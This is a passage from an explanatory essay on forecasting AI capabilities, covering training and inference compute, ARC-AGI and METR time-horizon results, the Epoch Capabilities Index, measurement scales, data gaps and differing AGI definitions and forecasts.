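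But Barnett counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced each idea. He left out unreported failures and much of the later work showing that the ideas still worked in larger models. Those omissions matter most for methods whose advantage grows with scale. Ho and colleagues note that LSTMs can be more efficient than Transformers in small training runs, so a researcher with only a small computer might have tried the Transformer and dropped it. Among innovations that needed significant computation, the amount used was also growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, a typical one in 2028 would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, or twelve days on a thousand H100s at full speed. Some of this growth may simply reflect researchers having more chips.

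The pace claim is therefore better supported for testing and using algorithms than for thinking of them. The Transformer took little computation to invent, but most of its estimated advantage appeared only after companies had trained much larger models. Companies also appear to use a lot of computation for testing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computation in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

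## How well does computation predict what current models can do?

If computation is a good measure of capability, anyone who knows how much computation went into training a model should be able to say roughly what it can do. The fairest test is within a family of models, where one developer uses the same methods at several sizes and little changes except the amount of computation.

### Models from the same family

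Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied two such families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They compared each model's training compute with its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had introduced this measure. Whitfill and colleagues inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores and measured the Llama ones on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They then fitted straight lines on logarithmic scales:

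log(horizon) = level + γ × log(training compute)

The level could differ for each combination of family and benchmark, but the slope γ had to be the same for all 30 data points. This shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing for the different levels (R² = 0.906).

The horizons levelled off among the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text. The largest has 405 billion parameters and the smallest 8 billion, so the largest took about 50 times the computation but had no more text to learn from. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by replacing each model's training compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss, according to the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. This correction raised R-squared to 0.949.

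The corrected slope is 0.454, so with ten times the computation a model can do tasks about 2.8 times as long, and doubling the task length takes about 4.6 times the computation. A curve with diminishing returns fits slightly better than the straight line, with an R-squared of 0.972, so some of the levelling off may be real. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider evidence from two model families decisive, but the fit covers about four orders of magnitude, and within these families training compute predicts capability well.

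### From the slope to a date

To make a forecast, they also needed to know how fast algorithms would improve. In their model, extra training compute lengthens the horizon directly, and extra computation for experiments lengthens it indirectly by producing better algorithms:

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic factor)

growth of algorithmic factor = r × growth of experimental compute

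Growth here means the yearly increase in a quantity's logarithm. A separate estimate for OpenAI puts r at about 0.95. If both kinds of computation grow at the same rate, the horizon should grow at 0.454 × (1 + 0.95), or about 0.89, times that rate. In OpenAI's records from 2018 to 2025, the horizon and the company's total research computation grew at nearly the same rate, so the estimates are reasonably consistent.

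The model implies that if computation takes twice as long to double, so does the horizon. Horizons had been doubling every seven months, so they would instead double every fourteen. Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which computation grows at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and then slows. Models would reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as they would if the old trend continued. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

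Diminishing returns would make the delays longer. Under the curved fit, models can complete one-week tasks with 50% reliability seven years later than on the old trend, compared with two years later under the straight-line fit.

The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that computation alone limits research into algorithms. The assumption itself rules out an explosion of progress driven by software alone. Whitfill and colleagues also tried adding human researchers to the model, with OpenAI's staff continuing to grow 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of computation in that version cut the growth of the horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%. But if algorithms kept improving at their old pace regardless of computation, the horizon's growth would fall by only about a quarter, because nearly half of that growth in the model comes from algorithms. Barnett's finding that many past innovations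 needed little computation is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

So the forecast assumes that computation both measures capability and sets the pace of research. The Llama and Qwen data support only the first assumption. The evidence for the second is mostly that two quantities grew steadily over the same seven years, which could also have happened if something else, such as investment or the number of researchers, were driving both.

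The projection is still untested because the slowdown hasn't started. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that spending on computation was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

### Models from different families

Whitfill and colleagues let every model family have its own level in their fit, so the high R-squared also doesn't show whether models from different companies, such as a Llama and a Qwen, can do equally long tasks when trained with equal compute.

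GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run used less computation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to post-training, the stages after pretraining, which include reinforcement learning. Most developers had used about a hundred times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to get much better results from post-training, which let them cut pretraining computation roughly tenfold without losing performance.

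Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. A developer that would once have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance with only $20 million of pretraining, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. Training compute counts operations in the two stages equally, although for a while their effects on performance were far from equal.

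Developers could expand post-training with little added computation only for a short time. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, they could expand it tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started with a hundredth of the computation used for pretraining would catch up in eight months, and any further expansion would add a lot of computation. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-5. The estimate of almost 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra supports that prediction. It is also about what Transformer calculated GPT-5 would have needed for pretraining if OpenAI had kept making each generation a hundred times larger.

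GPT-5 wasn't the only exception. According to Epoch AI, most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. The largest training runs were growing fivefold a year, or more than fiftyfold over that period. Some of the largest models weren't the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used well over three times GPT-4's training compute but didn't clearly beat its rivals. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

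Epoch AI found large benchmark gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but only the first step came with the usual hundredfold increase in computation. The two gains can't be compared exactly because Epoch AI used different benchmarks for each.

Small models provide more evidence. In December 2024 a version of o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the original version of Chollet's puzzles, using a huge amount of inference compute. In August 2026 Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B got the same score, according to *Results* from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs these tests. That model has 27 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as Chinchilla had in 2022. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it scored 42.4%. Eight months earlier the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had scored 37.6%, according to an ARC Prize post reproduced on the Longterm Wiki.

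Most developers of leading models don't publish their training compute, so outsiders can't say exactly how much less the small model needed. Matching scores on puzzles also doesn't prove that the models are equal on other tasks, since a developer can train a model on similar puzzles. But the timing fits Epoch AI's broader 2025 finding that open models small enough to run on a personal computer trailed the best models by less than a year.

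Across model families, training compute is a rough guide to capability. It correctly ranks GPT-3 far below GPT-6 Astra, which used thousands of times as much. It can easily put two models in the wrong order if their compute differs by a factor of ten or less, since one change in training methods improved capability about as much as a tenfold increase in compute.

### One model, many scores

Even perfect records of training compute would leave out inference compute, which made a large difference to o3's result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports two scores for the same system, 75.7% within the contest's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times the computation. The extra computation roughly halved the share of wrong answers, from 24.3% to 12.5%. Since the training compute was the same for both scores, it cannot explain the difference between them.

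A model's ranking can depend on its reasoning setting. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads one widely used index at its highest reasoning setting but only ties with its main rivals one setting lower.

At any one time, more inference compute tends to produce better scores. At the end of 2025, the best results on ARC-AGI-2 rose fairly steadily with the price per task, a rough proxy for inference compute.

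| System, late 2025 | Cost per task | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best contest entry | $0.20 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $2.20 | 37.6% |
| Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro | $30 | 54% |

Each step costs 11 to 14 times as much as the last and adds 14 to 16 percentage points. These are three different systems, and the contest entry faced a separate set of hidden puzzles, so the pattern may be partly luck. The contest figures come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). If the pattern had held, a score of 91% would have cost more than $10,000 per task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later the winning contest entry scored 91.25% with a program that can run offline, so the 2025 pattern was a very poor guide to the 2026 scores.

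### The ARC-AGI-3 results

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers the previous model in more detail, suggests that extra inference compute does not explain the 30-point gap. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in both setups and recorded the total cost of each run.

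| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The adapted setup cost less at every level. GPT-6 Astra used 49% fewer tokens in the adapted setup on the games it solved in both, so it did better with less computation.

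The setups differ in what information the model retains. The standard setup discards the model's hidden reasoning after each request and keeps only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup also keeps the reasoning, and it condenses the earlier parts of a long game into a summary.

OpenAI had complained about this in July 2026. Its article *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing old material tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder, that model's official score was 7.8%, and ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any company's special settings makes comparisons fair. The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, while the adapted one gives a better idea of what customers can get from OpenAI's model. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

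Surprisingly, in the standard setup in the table, the run with maximum effort got the best score and cost the least, while the run with no reasoning cost nearly twice as much. Presumably more reasoning about each move helps the model work out the game sooner and finish in fewer moves, so more computation per move can mean less computation per game. But more effort didn't always improve the score, since the model scored twice as well with no reasoning as with a little.

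ARC Prize also counts the player's actions, which are closer to what Chollet calls experience than to computation. In the adapted setup at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. This result is impressive evidence that the model learns new games efficiently, though ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

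### Easy questions about pictures

How much extra inference compute helps also depends on the task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

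The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text and symbols.

Kelly and colleagues don't establish why, but a likely reason is that reasoning can only work with what the model has already picked up from the picture. If the model misreads the colour of a letter, thinking for longer won't correct the mistake.

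The researchers wrote the questions to make models fail, and kept a question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once. The error rates therefore show little about how often models fail in ordinary use. The difference between pictures and text is harder to dismiss, and other research also finds that models are weak at vision. Current models do consistently badly on some questions in *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

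*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best model on the exam, GPT-6.2 Astra, was consistently right 92.4% of the time. The same model had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, where it had to discover the rules for itself. Its training compute was the same on both tests, so the amount of compute can't explain why it sometimes fails to read a sign. A forecaster who measures how much extra computation helps with text or games can't assume that it will help as much with pictures.

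## How does the choice of measure change what a forecast says?

A forecaster who doubts that computation is a good proxy for capability can instead extrapolate a measure of what models do. The two best-known measures are the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, and the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Since September 2024, the best models' scores on the index have risen in a nearly straight line. Time horizons have meanwhile doubled every few months, so a chart of them curves steeply upwards. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the two charts show essentially the same progress on axes with different scales.

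### Ratios, intervals and ranks

FLOP is a *ratio scale*. Zero means no operations, and a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP involves twice as much arithmetic as one of 10²⁶. Celsius is an *interval scale*, on which equal steps represent equal differences in temperature but the zero is a convention. A day at 20 °C isn't twice as hot as one at 10 °C, and in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50. A ranking is an *ordinal scale*, which gives only the order.

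The index is an interval scale at best, which means its zero is arbitrary and a percentage difference between two scores doesn't measure how much more capable one model is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which describes the method behind the index, gives GPT-5 a score of 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from about a year earlier, a score of 1.81, a difference of 46%. Epoch AI publishes the index with a different zero and unit, and on that version the same two models score 150 and 130, a difference of 15%.

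Rankings contain even less information. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 ranked first among 198 models, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, according to ProPakistani. It would also have ranked first with a thirty-point lead. Lewis imagines a company with a far better model ready to release. The company could break the record once by releasing that model directly, or a hundred times by releasing a hundred small upgrades on the way to it. On a chart of ranks, the second approach would look like a burst of progress, even though both end with the same model.

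### How to make progress explode

Hutter shows how a change of scale can make an approach to a limit look like an explosion. Suppose a perfect chess program has intelligence I = 1, and developers improve their own program so that it has intelligence t at time t. At time 1 it plays perfectly and can't improve further. If the same program is scored as 1 ÷ (1 − I) instead of I, its score grows without bound as t approaches 1.

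| Original score | Transformed score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |

The transformed score goes to infinity at time 1, although the program plays the same moves whichever score we use. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a gain of 0.001 on that scale makes a program only slightly better. But he acknowledges that among agents close to the limit, a tiny advantage might decide which survives.

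Something similar has happened with time horizons. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* is part of a discussion that compares models with people. Both succeed less often on longer tasks, so a model's horizon can be defined as the task length at which its success rate falls to the human rate. Suppose, for illustration, that the logarithm of the odds of success is 2 − 0.5 × log₂ t for people and 3 − 0.6 × log₂ t for a model, with t in minutes. These lines cross at 2¹⁰ minutes, or about 17 hours. If the model's slope improves from 0.6 to 0.55, they cross at 2²⁰ minutes, or about two years, and if it reaches 0.5, they never cross. The post's 444 billion minutes is about 840,000 years. Nobody could set a task that long, and a small error in either slope would change the figure enormously.

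The computer scientist Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), defines the technological singularity as exponential growth in measured intelligence "in an appropriate and reasonable scale". That condition matters because whether growth is exponential depends on the scale. If a score rises by one point a year, 2 to the power of that score doubles every year.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

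The index starts from a formula for the score that a model should get on a test:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α measures how sharply the test separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit stronger scores 73%, and a model two units stronger scores 88%.

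Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, then found the values of C, D and α that best reproduced them. The scores don't determine where the scale's zero is, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. They don't determine its unit either, so Ho and colleagues set both by giving one test, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1.

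A single number hides some differences between models. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding test, but several did worse than predicted on a test that involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on the image test.

The formula also determines which gains in test scores count as equal. Ho and colleagues chose a curve on which going from 50% to 73% is as much progress as going from 73% to 88%. Lewis points out that other curves can fit test scores just as well and would space the models differently. He considers this a fairly minor problem because the broad picture would stay the same.

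Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, up from 6 points a year before that. The newer trend line reaches 168 in mid-November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1. Globaia, which charts the index, reports a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, released that month. This is about five months ahead of the trend line but just inside the interval.

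The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI refits the whole index as it adds models and tests, and it changed its statistical method in November. Fable 5's record score of 161 in June had become 162.5 by September.

A high score on the index doesn't guarantee that a model can do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

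### How METR builds the time horizon

METR set out its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the successful attempts take. Each AI model then tries each task, usually six times. METR fits a curve for how the model's chance of success, p, falls as the human time t rises:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t

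The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, or 2^(a ÷ b). If a is 4 and b is 0.5, the horizon is 2⁸ minutes, a little over four hours. The same model would succeed 88% of the time on 16-minute tasks and 12% on 68-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that its professionals start each task with little context, like a new hire. Someone who knows the project would often be faster. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the AI has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of one and a half to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

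METR estimates a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 3.6 hours for GPT-5 and 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR considered any figure above 16 hours unreliable because its test had few tasks that long. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more. People had been timed on only five of them, and the times for the rest are estimates.

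Errors in the human completion times affect the estimated horizons more than they affect the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for such errors. This changed the doubling times by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. At one doubling every 131 days, that would shift the date of reaching any given horizon by about five months.

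In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. But when models had to design new AI tests, METR's staff judged none of the results useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

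A model's time horizon also depends on whether it can write out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes when it can't. The same researchers had forecast a horizon of 30 minutes for the end of the decade.

### Longer tasks and harder tasks

Minutes form a ratio scale, so one task can be twice as long as another, but a model with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Lewis points out that if capability rose in proportion to the horizon, that one upgrade would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. On the index, Opus 4.6 scored 5 points higher than Opus 4.5, which scored 24 points higher than GPT-4.

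Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the horizon when it compares the two measures, which removes most of this disagreement. Each doubling then counts as an equal step. Researchers can test whether these steps are equally hard for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task was for AIs, and compared this with the time it took people. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Lengthening tasks from 3 minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty than lengthening them from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

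This weakens any argument that relies on an early part of the trend, because a model could cross the flat stretch quickly without improving much. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall exponential growth, but they recommend rechecking the relationship between time and difficulty whenever somebody adds longer tasks.

### GPT-5 to 2030 on three scales

Ho and colleagues found that the best models had been gaining 0.55 capability units a year. They also fitted a formula that converts capability into a time horizon in minutes:

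time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Adding 0.55 to C each year multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6. The horizon therefore doubles roughly every four months, although the main text of their paper gives five months. The table extends this trend from GPT-5. The last column uses Epoch AI's finding that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. It describes the largest training runs in general, because GPT-5's run was unusually small.

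| August of | Capability units | Time horizon from the formula | Training compute (2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.65 | 3 hours | 1 |
| 2026 | 3.20 | 23 hours | 5 |
| 2027 | 3.75 | 175 hours | 25 |
| 2028 | 4.30 | 1,330 hours | 125 |
| 2029 | 4.85 | 10,100 hours | 625 |
| 2030 | 5.40 | 77,000 hours | 3,125 |

Someone reading the second column sees steady progress, while someone reading the third sees an explosion. They could also draw opposite conclusions about computation. Five times the computation goes with a gain of 0.55 units, which looks like diminishing returns, or with 7.6 times the task length, which looks like increasing returns. (Neither shows the effect of computation alone, since algorithms improved too.)

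If the capability trend continues, the best model of August 2030 should get 94% on a test where GPT-5 gets 50% and α is 1. We can't conclude that this model would be twice as capable as GPT-5, even though its index score of 5.40 would be about twice GPT-5's 2.65. On the public version of the index, the same gain would raise the score by only about 44%.

The time horizon column is easier to picture but harder to interpret. At 2,000 working hours a year, 77,000 hours is 38 years of one person's work. The formula has done well so far, giving about 14 hours for May 2026, when METR listed Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. But nobody has timed a person on a task that takes an entire career, and it isn't clear what such a task would be, since METR counts only tasks that can't easily be split into independent parts.

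The result also depends heavily on which years the forecaster uses to measure the trend. The next table starts from METR's figure for GPT-5 and applies three of the doubling times METR reported in January 2026.

| Trend measured since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon in August 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 1 working year |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 28 working years |
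| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 2,900 working years |

The trend in computation supports a claim about how much arithmetic developers will do if they keep spending. Predicting capability from a 3,000-fold increase in computation requires one of the other columns. If growth in computation slows, as in the projection by Whitfill and colleagues, those columns will probably change too.

### Has progress sped up?

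The same progress can look steady on one scale and explosive on another, so a gradual upward curve may only reflect the choice of scale. Smoothly stretching the vertical axis can't remove a sudden bend, however. The rise from 6 to 14 points a year in September 2024 is therefore better evidence of acceleration than the upward curve of the time horizon chart.

Lewis suggests that changes in the tests could also explain the bend. People design tests to tell current models apart, so the tests change as the models do. If the newer tests covered a narrower range of difficulty, the same improvement in a model would raise its scores more. Detecting this with the formula requires assuming that every test's curve has the same shape. Lewis thinks changes in the tests might even explain why the index and the time horizon both accelerated in 2024. That is possible, but the bend coincides with a known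 change in how developers trained their models, which makes a real acceleration more likely.

### Costa's audit

A researcher who forecasts capability from computation needs measurements of both for the same models. Costa (2026) planned to make such a forecast in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* but ended up auditing the data. He assembled public records on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Forty-three had an estimate of training compute and 26 had a time horizon from METR, but only seven had both.

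Costa found no estimate of training compute for any of the closed models from 2026 in his sample. All 35 open models had an estimate, but none had a time horizon on the current version of METR's test. METR had measured a few open models, such as gpt-oss-120b, on the earlier version, but using those results would mean combining two different scales.

Costa checked whether that would be safe by comparing the seven systems in his record with results from both versions. If the new test had changed every horizon by the same percentage, a graph of the logarithms of the new horizons against those of the old ones would have a slope of 1. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390, so a tenfold gap on the old test becomes about a sixteenfold gap on the new one. In METR's figures, GPT-5's horizon was 26 times that of the first GPT-4 model on the old test and is 61 times as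 long on the new one. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models hadn't changed.

Seven systems are too few to estimate the slope precisely, and Costa calculates that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31. He chose his 62 systems by hand, so the proportions don't describe AI models in general. But few models have both measurements, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to turn a forecast of computation into a forecast of ability. Costa concludes only that a forecast depends on a particular version of a particular test, not that forecasting is impossible.

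Imprecise measurements can make it hard to tell whether a forecast has come true. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that within weeks Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which already included her year-end prediction. At the 131-day doubling time, moving from the bottom of that interval to the top would take about sixteen months.

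### What counts as arrival

A forecaster who has chosen a measure still has to decide what level counts as success. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* treats the recent growth in horizons as a sign that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is perhaps three years away, but METR's chart doesn't show what horizon would count as AGI. If the horizon was 16 hours in May 2026 and doubles every 131 days, it would reach a working month in July 2027, a working year in November 2028 and ten working years in January 2030. Two people who accept the same data and trend could therefore give dates two and a half years apart because they chose different levels.

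Public forecasts differ in the same way. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He defines this as an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. His co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), but he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Hassabis has suggested training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did a few years later. Very few people could pass that test, so an AI could easily meet Legg's standard and fail Hassabis's.

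The researcher Ege Erdil gave two forecasts in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). They concern different events, and only one is a median date.

| Forecaster | Target | Forecast made in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
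| Erdil | An intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% chance before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

One person could believe both Legg's date and Erdil's 2040, even though they are more than a decade apart. Minimal AGI might arrive in 2027, and companies might then need until 2040 to make it reliable, build the robots and reorganise their work. Hassabis's forecast is also compatible with Legg's, since his target is harder and should come later.

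Hassabis and Erdil may really disagree. Hassabis expects a machine that can match the greatest human thinkers by about 2029, while Erdil thinks AI better than any expert is unlikely by then. But their targets differ, because Erdil's 20% requires an intelligence explosion as well as the resulting AI. He could give a higher probability to AI reaching Hassabis's target by some other route. Asking both of them for the probability of the same event by the same date would show whether they disagree. If Hassabis put the chance of a machine passing the 1911 test by the end of 2029 at 60% and Erdil put it at 25%, they would disagree about AI progress, rather than just using different measures.

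### Questions to ask of a dated forecast

Costa lists five things to check before fitting a trend, and they cover most of what a reader needs to know about the data. The last two questions below are about the forecast itself.

- What exactly is the forecaster predicting, and for which kinds of task? "Human-level" could refer to an average person, an expert or a whole profession.
- How many systems have measurements of both the cause and the result? A line through seven systems may look smooth by luck.
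- Has the test changed, and did anyone run the same models on both versions?
- How much computation, time and outside help did the models get? A higher score may come from a bigger budget.
- How many independent groups produced the data? In Costa's record, 52 of the 71 main quantitative results came from METR, so a flaw in its choice of tasks could affect nearly all of them.
- How likely does the forecaster think the event is by that date? "I expect it by 2029" could mean a 55% chance or a 95% one.
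- How far does the forecast go beyond anything people have measured? METR trusted its test up to 16 hours, and the trend from GPT-5 reaches almost five thousand times that by 2030.
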